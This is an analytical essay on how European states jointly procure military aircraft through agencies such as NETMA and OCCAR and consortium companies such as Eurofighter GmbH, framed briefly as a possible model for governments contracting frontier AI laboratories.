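# Government agencies that contract multinational consortia: NETMA, OCCAR and Eurofighter, and what they suggest for AI laboratories

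## Why European states buy military aircraft together, and who contracts whom

Groups of European states developed and bought the Tornado, the Eurofighter Typhoon and the A400M together. The Tornado is a strike aircraft from the later Cold War, the Eurofighter is a fighter that the Tornado states and Spain began in the 1980s, and the A400M is a military transport. For each aircraft, the partner states, meaning those that shared both the cost and the decisions, agreed on what they wanted and who would pay for what. An international agency then acted as their single customer and signed a contract with a prime contractor, the one company responsible to the customer for the whole aircraft. The prime contractor passed the work on to aerospace firms in the countries that were paying.

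Joint buying of this kind is common in Europe. *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* (Heuninckx, 2008) cites an estimate of 59 joint programmes between the Second World War and the end of the century, 24 of them for aircraft or helicopters. A few years later, Heuninckx's *Collaborative Programs* put the yearly volume at about €10 billion, or 21 to 27 per cent of what EU states spent on defence equipment and its development. Heuninckx has worked for one of the agencies and for the Belgian forces' procurement division.

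He also thought that its lessons might apply to joint procurement in other fields. People who propose joint AI projects look at the aircraft programmes because they let several governments direct work without merging or nationalising the firms that do it. Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo build the Eurofighter together and remain separate companies with other products and customers. The question is whether governments could contract several frontier AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, on similar terms.

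### Why governments share an aircraft

The first reason European states buy military aircraft together is to save money. Most of the cost of designing and testing a combat aircraft comes before the first one leaves the factory, and it depends little on how many are built. A state that buys two hundred alone can spread that cost over only those two hundred. In a written answer in Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, the defence minister Baroness Symons gave the standard case for cooperation: partners share the cost of development, longer production runs make each unit cheaper, and forces that expect to fight together gain from cooperating on equipment.

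Sharing development can save each partner money even when it raises the total cost. *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, found five programmes for which the defence ministry had costed both a joint and a national option. In all five, the joint option cost more in total. Developing the Eurofighter with three partners would cost 196 per cent of the estimate for a national fighter, and developing the Tornado with two partners 161 per cent. But Britain had to pay only about a third of the Eurofighter's development cost, or roughly 65 per cent of the estimate for going alone. A partner with a smaller share would save more. The auditors treated these figures with caution because the national aircraft were never built, so the estimates for them cannot be checked.

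The gain from longer production runs is less certain. In 1998 the four Eurofighter states signed for 620 aircraft, far more than any of them wanted for itself. Consultants working for the National Audit Office estimated that the unit cost of defence equipment can fall by up to 10 per cent each time output doubles. But they also estimated that joint programmes achieve only about half the economies of scale of national ones, because partner states divide the work and insist on production lines at home.

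Common equipment should bring benefits for decades after it is bought. Air forces with the same aircraft can draw on each other's spares in an emergency and share the upkeep, which Heuninckx estimates at half or more of a weapon system's lifetime cost. He cites studies in which common support saves up to 15 per cent of the upkeep cost. These benefits depend on the aircraft staying alike, which the Tornados did not. The planners had assumed that the three air forces would operate the Tornado in much the same way, but they operated it differently, and only 30 per cent of the later modifications were common to all three.

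States also buy together to secure work for their own industries. Heuninckx writes that states in joint programmes often care more about domestic employment and technological independence than about the efficiency of European industry as a whole. In the EH101 helicopter programme, for example, Britain wanted more aircraft than Italy did, but the two split the development cost equally because Italy chiefly wanted the industrial work. The partners allocated that work mainly by hours of labour rather than by value.

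A joint project is also harder to cancel than a national one, because a government that withdraws has to face its partners. Heuninckx counts this peer pressure among the expected benefits. The pressure has limits, since all four Eurofighter states later cut the numbers they had first declared.

Comparing a joint aircraft with a national one matters mostly to the few states that could build their own. France joined the early talks on what became the Eurofighter, but it wanted a version that could fly from carriers, left in 1985 and developed its own fighter. Most European states cannot do that, and their alternative to a joint programme is to buy an existing aircraft, usually an American one, with little say over its design. Heuninckx judges that, for the most expensive systems, joint procurement is the only option that lets these states both shape the aircraft and afford it. He also reports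 the opposite view, that joint programmes waste time and money and ministries should avoid them. Settling that dispute would require the full record of costs and delays. But even if a national programme would have cost less in total, that matters little to a state that cannot build its own aircraft and has ruled out buying American.

### Joint development, licensed production and the lead nation

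States can buy weapons together in several ways. The loosest is reciprocal trade, in which each country develops one weapon of a family and buys the others from its partners. According to Heuninckx, this has worked only for missiles. In licensed production, or coproduction, one country's firms design the weapon to that country's needs, and firms elsewhere build it, often under licence. The junior partners gain factories and some security of supply, but they learn less because the design is largely finished before they join. They usually pay no direct share of its development.

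Joint development, which Heuninckx calls codevelopment, is more demanding for everyone involved. The partner states have to agree on one set of military requirements before design begins, and firms from all of them design the aircraft and usually build it together. The Tornado, the Eurofighter and the A400M were all developed this way. The Eurofighter partners took a year from the start of the feasibility studies to agree how the aircraft should perform, and another three years to settle which parts could be based on existing designs.

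The choice of who buys a weapon is separate from the choice of who designs it. Older joint programmes often had a lead nation, one government that placed the contracts and managed the work for the rest. The British defence ministry's policy paper *Multi-National Defence Co-operation* describes the same choice in military cooperation generally, where nations can work as rough equals or one can provide a framework to which others make smaller contributions. Countries that pay more tend to have more influence. In the concept phase of the American-led Joint Strike Fighter, later the F-35, Britain paid around 10 per cent of the cost, and the National Audit Office expected it to have correspondingly limited influence.

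Governments can also agree on a common core and then sign separate contracts, as Britain and France did for the Storm Shadow cruise missile. In the three aircraft programmes, by contrast, governments make decisions jointly, share funding proportionally and deal with industry through a single international agency. Heuninckx describes this arrangement as more balanced than relying on a lead nation, and says European states came to prefer it.

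### The three programmes

Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom are the Tornado's partner states (NATO, *Summary Note for Council*, 2025), and Spain joined them for the Eurofighter. Each fighter first had its own NATO agency, NAMMA for the Tornado and NEFMA for the Eurofighter. Since 1996 the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency (NETMA) has served both. Eurofighter (2022) calls it the "primary customer interface with industry". The customer for the A400M is the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation (OCCAR), a treaty body outside NATO that runs many programmes. It acts for seven launch states (Airbus, 2019).

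| | Tornado | Eurofighter Typhoon | A400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner states | Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Germany, Italy, Spain, United Kingdom | Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain, Turkey, United Kingdom |
| Agency | NAMMA; NETMA from 1996 | NEFMA; NETMA from 1996 | OCCAR |
| Prime contractor | Panavia Aircraft GmbH | Eurofighter Jagdflugzeug GmbH | Airbus Military, later Airbus |
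| Launch | 1969 (company founded) | 1986 (company founded) | 2003 (contract signed) |
| First flight or delivery | First flight 1974 | First flight 1994, first deliveries 2003 | First delivery 2013 |

Panavia and Eurofighter GmbH are consortium companies. National aerospace firms jointly own each company, which signs as prime contractor and passes most of the work back to its owners. Airbus Military, by contrast, was a subsidiary of a single group, EADS, which had grown out of national firms.

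### One order, from the ministers' signatures to the air force

Governments interested in the A400M gave a figure of 291 aircraft in their first declaration of intent, according to Bruxelles2's *The Airbus A400M* (2009). On 19 June 2001, at the Le Bourget air show, defence ministers signed a memorandum of understanding for 196.

A memorandum of understanding, or MoU, is the founding agreement between the governments in a joint programme. It sets out the programme's aims and timetable, names the body that will manage it, and specifies how the states will divide orders, costs, work and decisions. But Heuninckx notes that lawyers usually regard an MoU as not legally binding. In the A400M programme, Italy and Portugal withdrew between the declaration of intent and the final contract, and Germany, Britain, Spain and Turkey reduced their planned orders. The total fell to 180 aircraft, the minimum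 Airbus had thought it needed to begin production.

Most of the later trouble with an MoU comes from two figures, each state's cost share and its work share. The cost share is the part of the programme's cost that the state pays, and the work share is the part of the work that its industry receives. Under the rule of juste retour, the two must match within each programme. On the Tornado and the Eurofighter, both shares depended on how many aircraft a state said it would take, so a change in one government's order moved work between countries. When Germany cut its Tornado order by 98 aircraft, the British work share rose from 42.5 to 47.7 per cent.

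Once the MoU is in place, the agency can sign the contract. OCCAR and Airbus Military signed the A400M contract in Bonn on 27 May 2003, after several postponements. The German parliament first had to approve Germany's order for 60 aircraft (Agence Europe, *After seven years of delays, contract for A400M finally signed*, 2003). France ordered 50, Spain 27, Britain 25, Turkey 10, Belgium seven and Luxembourg one (AFP, *Ambitious European A400M project gets final go-ahead*, 2003).

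According to Heuninckx, the partner states often negotiate the main contract with industry themselves, in parallel with the MoU, and then give the agency the finished contract to sign and manage. How much an agency may decide alone depends on its rules.

The prime contractor then subcontracts the work. In a consortium company, unusually, the subcontractors are also the prime contractor's shareholders. Eurofighter, the consortium company in Munich, describes its job as coordinating design, production and upgrades, while its owners do most of the building. Airbus divided work on the A400M largely as it had for its airliners, though here too the customer states expected work in return for their orders.

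Finished aircraft pass through the same chain in reverse. The first A400M was due in 2009, 77 months after signature (*Final Go-Ahead for A400M Military Airlifter*, 2003), but arrived in August 2013. OCCAR first granted type acceptance on behalf of all seven states, confirming that the design met the standard in the contract. The French procurement agency could then accept the individual aircraft and pass it to the air force (Al Defaiya, *Airbus Military A400M Receives OCCAR Type Acceptance*, 2013). The public ceremony took place two months after delivery (Fredericks, *Reporting for duty*, 2013). Later aircraft took the same route. On one day in March 2018, Airbus handed two to OCCAR, which represented Germany for one and France for the other (Airbus, *Double A400M delivery launches celebrations of 20th anniversary of OCCAR Convention signature*, 2018).

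Payments run in the opposite direction, from national budgets through the agency to the prime contractor and then to its subcontractors. The agency spends very little of this money on itself. NETMA, which keeps separate budgets for the two aircraft, had administrative expenditure of €54.2 million in 2024, according to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). A single contract between NETMA and Eurofighter GmbH, to keep the Typhoon fleets supplied and flying from August 2021 to the end of 2026, is worth €3.9 billion, or about €720 million a year, which is some thirteen times what the agency costs to run.

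A single MoU seldom covers an aircraft's whole life. Governments often sign separate ones for development, production and support, and production may itself be divided into tranches, batches that each have their own contract and standard of equipment. Industry then has a contract only for the phase that the current MoU covers. The A400M states ordered their aircraft in 2003, but their first support contract, in 2016, covered only France, Spain and Britain. Airbus and OCCAR did not sign one for all the states until 2019. Heuninckx points out that when a government joins a programme organised in this way, neither it nor its partners know what the whole commitment will be.

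## The agencies that act as customer: NAMMA, NETMA and OCCAR

NETMA and OCCAR do much the same job. Both sign the contracts, while the states behind them make most of the decisions. But governments set up NETMA inside NATO for two aircraft, whereas OCCAR has its own treaty and handles whatever programmes its members assign to it, from frigates to night-vision goggles.

### NETMA and the two organisations behind it

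The NATO Multirole Combat Aircraft Development and Production Management Agency (NAMMA) worked for NAMMO, an organisation whose members were the Tornado partner states. Its Eurofighter counterpart, NEFMA, worked for NEFMO, whose members were the Eurofighter partner states. In 1996 NAMMO and NEFMO jointly formed NETMA to take over from both agencies, but the two organisations stayed separate, and each still directs the work on its own aircraft.

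NETMA gets its legal status from NATO. A charter makes it the executive body of NAMMO and NEFMO, which are NATO production and logistics organisations. Such organisations let a few allies run their own programme inside NATO. According to NETMA's 2024 accounts, published by NATO in 2025, the agency pays no tax on its operations and follows NATO's financial and personnel regulations. NATO's board of auditors examines its books and reports to the North Atlantic Council, where every ally has a seat. The Council does not manage the programmes. It handled the 2024 audit by silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects before the deadline.

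The states that fund NETMA control it. Each organisation has a board of directors, and the two boards together approve NETMA's budget. A joint steering committee of the three Tornado states controls the agency's work on that aircraft, and a committee of the four Eurofighter states does the same for the Eurofighter. NETMA has no capital and may not borrow, so it calls on the states to contribute to its running costs in advance, normally every quarter. If one government fell short, NETMA would expect the others to make up the difference.

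NETMA has 253 posts and is based in Hallbergmoos, near Munich. Its staff are civilians and military officers on secondment from the four states. Four directors lead it, one for each state. Three divisions manage the Eurofighter with industry and one manages the Tornado, while others handle contracts, finance and administration. Staff account for 81 per cent of administrative spending, which NETMA puts at about 0.9 per cent of the states' total spending on its programmes. That implies a total of roughly €6 billion a year.

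NETMA can buy office services and software on its own authority, within limits that it brought into line with NATO's in July 2024. The auditors objected that it had paid €220,479 for one-year software licences that ran almost entirely in 2025, without the approval that NATO requires for commitments in a future year. NETMA's rules did not specify who could give such approval or up to what amount. The auditors also wanted the agency to open its cleaning and security contracts to competition, which NETMA thought unnecessary.

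NETMA has much less freedom over the aircraft themselves. The National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011) explains that NETMA coordinates the project and manages the contractual relationship with industry, but the partner states make the decisions. All four have to agree before an upgrade can go ahead.

### From a national requirement to a signed amendment

An upgrade begins with an air force's need. In the mid-2000s the RAF needed its Eurofighters to attack ground targets, and its need was more urgent than its partners'. Britain paid for a change of its own to its oldest aircraft, but went through the joint procedure for the Tranche 2 aircraft.

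In that procedure, the states first agree on what they want, and industry responds with a proposal. Industry received the first request for the Tranche 2 upgrade in April 2005 and took a year to provide an acceptable proposal. The states later tried to shorten this step by writing their requirements in smaller portions and a standard format, so that industry could understand them and find solutions faster.

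NETMA then checks the price through a formal process called price investigation, which covers modifications to the aircraft, separate tasks on the engine and additional support work. This check matters more than it would in an ordinary purchase because the customer has no rival bid for comparison.

Once they receive a proposal, the four governments have a suggested limit of 40 working days to decide, which the National Audit Office found they could have difficulty meeting. For the Tranche 2 upgrade, they also had to agree on the use of test aircraft and equipment. Because the decision needs consensus and the time limit is only suggested, a ministry that is short of money or sees no need for the upgrade can delay the other three by not answering.

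Once all four states agree, NETMA can sign the amendment with Eurofighter GmbH, or with the engine consortium Eurojet if the change concerns the engine. The agency then tracks the contractor's tasks and milestones and matches its invoices to a payment plan. The auditors expected the first upgraded Tranche 2 aircraft from June 2012, seven years after the request. By then the states had agreed to consolidate their twelve joint support and upgrade contracts into four, which should leave fewer documents to amend.

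### OCCAR and its Convention

OCCAR grew out of a Franco-German initiative in the 1990s. France, Germany, Britain and Italy signed its founding treaty at Farnborough on 9 September 1998, and the treaty entered into force on 28 January 2001, according to OCCAR. The full text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on the Establishment of the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation* (2007). In the preamble, the four governments called for better ways to manage joint programmes and described OCCAR as a practical step towards a European armaments agency.

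Article 39 of the Convention gives OCCAR full legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own property and bring legal proceedings in its own name. Its Board of Supervisors holds these powers and may delegate them to the Director or authorise him to sign a particular contract.

The Board is the higher of OCCAR's two parts. Each member state sends its defence minister or a delegate, and the Board meets at least twice a year. It approves the budgets, writes the procurement rules and decides who gets contracts, unless it has given that decision to a committee. The Director attends meetings but cannot vote.

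He heads the other part, the Executive Administration, which carries out the Board's decisions. The Board appoints him for three years and can renew the appointment once. The Administration has a central office in Bonn and a division for each programme or group of programmes. Under Article 20, these divisions are to have "the greatest possible degree of autonomy" in day-to-day management. The article also forbids dual manning, in which two states each put someone in the same job.

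Article 18 makes unanimity the default for every decision. But under Articles 15 and 17, only the states that take part in a programme decide on it. Italy belongs to OCCAR but did not buy the A400M, so it has no vote on that aircraft. Turkey bought the A400M without belonging to OCCAR. Article 38 allows for this by letting an outside state join a programme on terms that require that state's agreement to decisions about the programme. Each programme's own agreement sets out how its participants decide.

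Annex IV lists the exceptions to unanimity. The current version is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors modifying Annex IV to the Convention* (2025). The Board adopted it in Rome on 10 June 2014, but every member had to accept it, and it took effect only on 15 March 2017.

| Decision | Original rule | Rule since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting members, adopting OCCAR's regulations, organising the Executive Administration, appointing the Director | Reinforced qualified majority | Reinforced qualified majority |
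| Assigning a programme to OCCAR, making agreements with outside states or organisations, appointing the Deputy Director | Unanimity | Reinforced qualified majority |
| Creating or dissolving committees | Majority of voting rights | Majority of voting rights |
| Decisions within a programme | As the programme agreement provides | As the programme agreement provides |
| Anything without a rule of its own | Unanimity | Unanimity |

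The term "reinforced qualified majority" is misleading because it refers to a blocking rule, under which a proposal fails if states with ten votes between them oppose it. Each of the four founding states has ten votes, so any one of them can still block a decision alone. The existing members decide how many votes a newcomer receives, and a newcomer with fewer than ten needs other states' votes to block a proposal. The 2017 change therefore made it easier to bring in new programmes and partners over a small member's objection, without weakening the founders' vetoes.

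Under these rules, OCCAR has grown from six programmes in 2001 to 26 now, with an operating budget of about €8 billion a year, according to *The role of the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation* by its director, Joachim Sucker (2026). He expects 34 programmes by the end of 2026. Current programmes include the FREMM frigates, the Boxer armoured vehicle and an air and missile defence system. OCCAR's members are France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, Belgium and Spain, and Sucker expects the Netherlands to become the seventh this year. Fourteen countries, including Australia, take part in its programmes, and Japan, India and Brazil are observers. Sucker also writes that OCCAR's model delivers on time and within budget, but the A400M, first delivered four years late, is an obvious exception.

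The OCCAR Convention replaces juste retour with a global balance across programmes. Article 24 also requires that OCCAR generally award contracts and subcontracts after competitive tendering. OCCAR must publish its selection criteria before bidding starts, and a losing company can ask why it lost. However, OCCAR may restrict a competition to firms from the participating states for reasons of defence and security, or to strengthen European industry.

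Under Article 28, OCCAR must seek firm or fixed prices wherever possible. Such prices put the risk of cost overruns on the contractor, but only if the customer does not keep changing its order and the contractor can survive the loss.

### How NETMA and OCCAR compare

On paper OCCAR is the more independent of the two. It is backed by a treaty and has enough programmes to survive the end of any one of them, whereas NETMA exists for two aircraft. But neither agency can overrule its members. The privileges in the Convention, such as inviolable premises and exemption from direct taxes, protect OCCAR from national courts and tax offices, but not from the defence ministers who pay for its programmes, because they or their delegates make up its Board and vote on its decisions.

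The Convention tries to make OCCAR's staff independent of their governments. Under Article 22, they may not hold paid government jobs, and each declares in writing that they will neither seek nor accept instructions from any government. The member states promise to respect the international character of the staff's work. NETMA, by contrast, relies on secondees, who can expect to return to a national ministry or air force, and its leadership has one director for each state.

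This contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because OCCAR can also use secondees, whom the Convention classes as experts rather than staff, and it takes account of which states participate when it fills its posts. It is hard to know whether a written promise outweighs the prospect of a career at home. Secondment also has a practical advantage, because an officer from one of the air forces is likely to know what that air force needs and whom to call there.

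NETMA probably knows its products better than OCCAR does. It and its predecessors have dealt with the same two aircraft and the same consortia for decades, and it has a division for engineering and project delivery. OCCAR has to spread its expertise over ships, vehicles, missiles and aircraft, although its programme divisions can specialise. Article 29 lets OCCAR call on its members' national authorities to check price, cost and quality. Both agencies have trouble recruiting. NETMA underspent its 2024 staff budget by €1.6 million because posts stayed empty or took longer than expected to fill, and Sucker lists recruiting good staff among the challenges OCCAR faces as it grows.

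### How much should governments delegate?

Heuninckx thinks that the states give their agencies too little authority. National administrations prefer to direct the agency closely, so a joint programme pays for officials in the agency and for more officials in the capitals to supervise them. He argues that if the states let the agency decide more, they could cut their own staff and the total overhead might fall. He also reports a harsher view, that such bodies are not really procurement agencies because they do not make procurement decisions for the states. That is too strong for OCCAR, which negotiates and signs contracts in its own name, but it is fair for Eurofighter upgrades, which the states decide on themselves. Heuninckx was working for OCCAR when he wrote this, so he was recommending more power for his own employer, though he made clear that the views were his own.

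The money for these programmes comes from national budgets, and ministers have to explain to parliament how it was spent. OCCAR could not sign the A400M contract until the German parliament had approved Germany's order. Article 44 of the OCCAR Convention lets national auditors examine any document OCCAR holds on a programme in which their state takes part, so that they can report to their parliaments. In 2011, Britain's National Audit Office concluded that the country had not yet secured value for money from the Eurofighter. Although NETMA managed the joint contracts, the office directed this finding at the Ministry of Defence and reported it to the House of Commons.

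This answer justifies national control over total spending and any large new commitment. It is less convincing for a small modification covered by funds already approved. Governments could set a ceiling below which the agency signs alone and reports afterwards, and auditors could still inspect every file. For OCCAR, this would not require a treaty change, because the Board can already delegate contract awards to a committee and its signing powers to the Director.

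Joint decisions are harder when the partners want different things. In 2008–09 the RAF flew its Typhoons for 10,000 hours, while each of the other three air forces flew fewer than 4,000. Britain had good reason to want upgrades sooner, and its partners to wait. An agency with the power to decide would have had to choose between them and spend some governments' money against their wishes. Officials on the Eurofighter have lost time repeating each other's work, and their governments have disagreed over what to buy. Delegation can save that time, but it is much less likely to resolve the disagreements.

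### What the agency can do to its contractor

Even an agency that can decide little alone has several ways to put pressure on the company it contracts. One is to refuse acceptance if it finds a shortfall. OCCAR was the agency that granted acceptance for the A400M.

Payments give NETMA more frequent opportunities to challenge the contractor. It ties them to milestones, which are defined stages of the work, and can question an invoice if the contractor has not reached the relevant one. The contractor certifies some milestones itself. NETMA's auditors review these declarations and check that the companies have proper internal controls and follow them. This saves the agency a great deal of inspection but requires some trust in the contractor's own procedures.

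Audit also extends to prices and property. A customer without a competing offer needs to know what the work should cost, and that cost can change for reasons unrelated to the aircraft. In Britain, companies could recover agreed overheads through their Typhoon contracts. When the government retired the Harrier and cut the Tornado fleet, the ministry forecast that industry's hourly labour charge would rise by 19 per cent by 2014 if nothing changed, because fewer contracts would have to cover the cost of the same factories. Price investigation can reveal such an increase, but removing it would require a smaller industry or more work.

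The states also own equipment inside the contractors' plants. NETMA's auditors inspect the property of NAMMO and NEFMO that industry holds. Under Article 33 of the OCCAR Convention, prototypes, tooling and test beds from a programme belong to the states that funded them. Ownership should make it harder for a contractor to withhold such equipment or use it freely, but a government could not do much with the tooling without the engineers who know how to use it.

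Another task is configuration control, the authority to decide which changes go into the design. The Convention lists it among OCCAR's possible tasks, and NETMA runs a formal change process for the Eurofighter. Without it, a contractor could alter parts to suit its own production, and the customers would no longer know exactly what they were flying. An air force that wants a change has to go through the same process.

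If these measures fail, both sides may agree to turn to a conciliation committee within OCCAR's Board, under Article 49 of the Convention. The article also directs OCCAR to include conciliation and an arbitration clause in its programme contracts. OCCAR is generally immune from national courts, but not when a contractor seeks to enforce an arbitration award under one of these contracts. This makes OCCAR a more credible customer than an agency that could claim immunity from enforcement.

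The agency cannot easily threaten to take its business elsewhere, because once a consortium has designed a fighter, no other company can readily take over the work. If the agency withholds a payment or imposes a penalty, the loss passes to the national firms that own the consortium company, and the partner governments joined the programme to protect jobs at those firms. Even when NETMA has a sound case under the contract, one of its own governments may prefer not to press it.

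## The consortium companies: Panavia, Eurofighter GmbH and Eurojet

Eurofighter Jagdflugzeug GmbH, NETMA's contract partner for the Eurofighter, builds almost nothing itself. Its owners build the aircraft as its subcontractors. The company had 416 employees in 2020, whereas suppliers to the programme employ more than 100,000 people, according to Eurofighter's *The Programme*. Panavia works the same way for the Tornado, and two more consortium companies, Turbo-Union and Eurojet, supply the engines.

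Panavia, Eurofighter and Eurojet are GmbHs, the German form of a private limited company, while Turbo-Union is a British limited company. A GmbH can sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and its owners normally risk only the capital they have put into it. The owners can also give its managing directors binding instructions, which shareholders in a German public company cannot do. This suits a joint venture, because the parent companies keep close control of a company that is legally separate from them.

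### Who owns them

| Company | Product | Founding firms | Later owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panavia Aircraft GmbH | Tornado | British Aircraft Corporation, MBB, Fiat | Airbus 42.5%, BAE Systems 42.5%, Leonardo 15% |
| Turbo-Union Ltd | RB199 engine for the Tornado | Rolls-Royce, MTU, Fiat | Rolls-Royce, MTU, Avio |
| Eurofighter Jagdflugzeug GmbH | Eurofighter Typhoon | British Aerospace, MBB, Aeritalia, CASA | Airbus 46%, BAE Systems 33%, Leonardo 21% |
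| Eurojet Turbo GmbH | EJ200 engine for the Eurofighter | Rolls-Royce, MTU, Fiat, SENER | Rolls-Royce, MTU, Avio, ITP |

Eurofighter began with one airframe firm from each partner state. Germany's MBB became part of DASA, the aerospace arm of Daimler-Benz, in 1989. In 2000 DASA and Spain's CASA joined the EADS group, now Airbus. *Executive Summary of the socio-economic contribution by the Eurofighter Tranche 4* (2024), a study from the German aerospace industry association BDLI, gives the shares in development as 33, 33, 21 and 13 per cent. Airbus holds 46 per cent, the sum of the German 33 and the Spanish 13, which makes it the largest shareholder but not a majority one. Airbus is also partly French, although France is not a partner state.

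The mergers changed the companies' ownership much more than the division of work. Years after EADS had absorbed the German and Spanish firms, its branches in those countries still had separate roles as Eurofighter partners, and each country kept its own assembly line.

### What the company does and what its owners keep

Eurofighter GmbH signs the main contract, coordinates its owners' work, and has to ensure that the parts function together as one aircraft. It also markets the aircraft abroad, as Panavia did with the Tornado.

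Governments have limited how much the prime contractor can decide, although the top civil servant at the British defence ministry wanted it, when planning began, to choose equipment with as little official involvement as possible. He thought this was a lesson of the Tornado. When the airframe firms ran a competition for the radar, all four governments had to approve the tender documents and then endorse the winner, according to *Eurofighter Typhoon Part 1* (Ritchie, 2025), a history written for the RAF. Firms received the first tender in December 1986, and the governments did not settle on a radar until May 1990.

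Agreeing on even a temporary part could take a year. The first prototypes needed an existing engine because the new one would not be ready in time. Eurofighter recommended the Tornado's RB199 in May 1987, and by September NEFMA, the agency at the time, had checked the recommendation and found it valid. Germany preferred an American engine and did not agree to the RB199 until the summer of 1988.

The owner companies do most of the work of making a fighter. They employ the designers, run the factories, test the aircraft and manage the suppliers. Each assembles its own country's aircraft but makes certain parts for all the countries' aircraft. For example, Leonardo builds the left wing and Airbus's Spanish branch builds the right.

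Because the knowledge stays with the owners, a government can sometimes bypass the consortium and buy useful work directly from one of them. Britain has bought maintenance from BAE Systems and engine support from Rolls-Royce this way. In 2011 the National Audit Office found that both firms were largely meeting their targets, while the joint contracts for spares and repairs suffered from shortages and long waits. The RAF was taking parts from some Typhoons to keep others flying. The national and joint contracts cover different tasks, so the comparison does not prove that a national contract would have solved the problem with spares.

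### The owners as subcontractors

Eurofighter GmbH is supposed to make sure its owners meet deadlines, prices and quality standards when they work as its subcontractors, but the owners choose the people who supervise its management. According to Eurofighter, for example, the shareholders' representatives made the head of Airbus's combat aircraft business chairman of the supervisory board in 2019. The new chief executive came from BAE Systems. There was good reason to appoint both men, who knew the industry well. But if the chief executive had wanted to penalise Airbus for late work, he would have had to answer to a board led by the manager responsible for much of that work.

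For years the company lacked even the contracts it needed to do this. Its owners agreed on a plan to give it more power over development and production, according to Defense News' *Eurofighter may be prime contractor for Typhoon fighter jet*. They were under growing pressure to cut costs and remove the causes of delay before the governments signed for a second batch of aircraft, which they did in December 2004. In June 2007, four years after the Typhoon entered service, Aviation International News' *Eurofighter can penalize suppliers* (2007) reported that the company could finally write real production subcontracts, with penalty clauses, for its four partner firms. Its chief executive, Aloysius Rauen, called this "a revolution".

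A penalty clause gives the management a claim against an owner, but the owners still appoint the management. The clause is likely to work best when one firm's delay costs the others money, since they then have a reason to support the penalty. If all of them are late, none has much interest in strict enforcement.

Owners can also bring their governments' preferences into the company. In 1987, while the competition for a more capable radar was still under way, Germany wanted to fit a simpler one first and replace it later. Ritchie writes that Eurofighter's representative put this idea to the governments' steering committee, apparently as a "German mouthpiece". The British official present objected that this would end the competition.

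### Who pays when one partner fails

A consortium company with little capital of its own cannot absorb a large loss, so it has to pass the loss to the partner at fault, share it among the owners or leave it with the governments. The development contracts of 1988 limited how much industry had to bear. They set a maximum price, and industry had to bear half of any costs between 96 and 100 per cent of that price. It also had to bear all costs above the maximum, up to a limit of 75 per cent of its allowable profit.

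Suppose the maximum price was 100 million marks, the allowable profit was 8 million, and costs reached 110 million. Industry would pay 2 million of the costs just below the maximum and at most 6 million of the 10 million above it. Someone else, presumably the governments, would have to pay the remaining 4 million. A large overrun could therefore eliminate the firms' profit but would cost them little beyond that.

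The cap also does not settle how partners compensate each other. A late radar, for example, would have delayed MBB, the German airframe firm, and Germany did not want to pay for the delay. It had particular reason to worry because Ferranti, the British firm leading the bid that Britain favoured, was in deep financial trouble. Germany still wanted financial protection after GEC, a much larger British company, agreed in January 1990 to buy Ferranti's radar business.

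To solve this, Britain promised in a side letter to the development MoU to cover MBB's extra costs if the radar was late or defective. GEC and its partners in the radar consortium would back this promise with a guarantee, with a proposed ceiling of 200 million marks. Negotiating it took more than three months, and the British procurement chief had to fly to Rome and Madrid to secure Italian and Spanish participation. Germany's insistence on a special guarantee suggests that the ordinary contracts did not already protect it.

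A weak partner can create costs even before it fails to deliver. In 1988 the British ambassador in Madrid warned that SENER, the Spanish founding member of Eurojet, had "no significant technical capability". Its planned factory was still a green field. British officials expected Rolls-Royce to give SENER extensive help, but the British government would not accept financial liability for it. Spain had a place in the engine company because it was helping to pay for the aircraft, whether or not it had a firm ready to do the work.

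### The flight control software

The Eurofighter is aerodynamically unstable by design. This makes it agile, but a pilot can fly it only with computers that constantly adjust its control surfaces. A serious software error could therefore cause a crash.

British Aerospace had already tested an unstable design with computerised controls on its experimental EAP, which first flew in 1986, according to BAE Systems' *Remembering a flight to the future*. But for the Eurofighter, work on the flight control system began with an order from DASA in Germany to GEC in Britain, and the partners split the software four ways.

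The split caused trouble when GEC's avionics business tried to put the software together. Brown (1995), in *Eurofighter crash-lands in audit*, reported that the four parts would not work properly together and had to go back. Only DASA had a test bed that could run all the computers at once, so GEC had to test them separately and could not easily find the cause. The partners had also divided some of the hardware, with two companies in two countries developing the electronic boards for the unit that reads the pilot's control stick.

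The first flight slipped as a result. In February 1993 the defence minister Jonathan Aitken told Parliament that the aircraft should fly that year, though software approval was taking longer than expected. He also blamed a review of the programme and the changes ministers made after it (Hansard 1993). In November he said that thorough ground testing had pushed the forecast to April 1994, but that he saw no sign of a major design problem (Hansard 1993). The aircraft flew in March 1994, but a later version of the software then delayed the first two-seater by about six months, according to Douglas Barrie of *Flight International*.

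The main official investigation was the National Audit Office's *Eurofighter 2000* (1995). According to Brown, it found that Britain's development costs were £662 million, or 23 per cent, over budget and that development was three years late. Keeping older aircraft in service in the meantime would cost the RAF another £104 million. The auditors named the division of work between the four countries as the main cause of the delay. Barrie's report on the audit gives an overrun of £2.2 billion, but this refers to Britain's cost for the whole programme, which had reached £14.9 billion.

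In a passage that Barrie quotes, the auditors also wrote that the consortium company, Eurofighter, had been "unable to impose its authority" because the lines of accountability were blurred. GEC and DASA blamed each other, and Eurofighter could not settle the dispute.

British Aerospace, DASA and GEC eventually formed a joint venture to take over the flight control work, which put the two firms that had been blaming each other on the same team. Steve Marsh, Eurofighter's assistant project director, said progress had improved by mid-1996, and told Barrie that the original order "wasn't an ideal way to do it". Marsh was describing his own company's recovery, and software often improves as it matures, so the joint venture may not account for all of the improvement.

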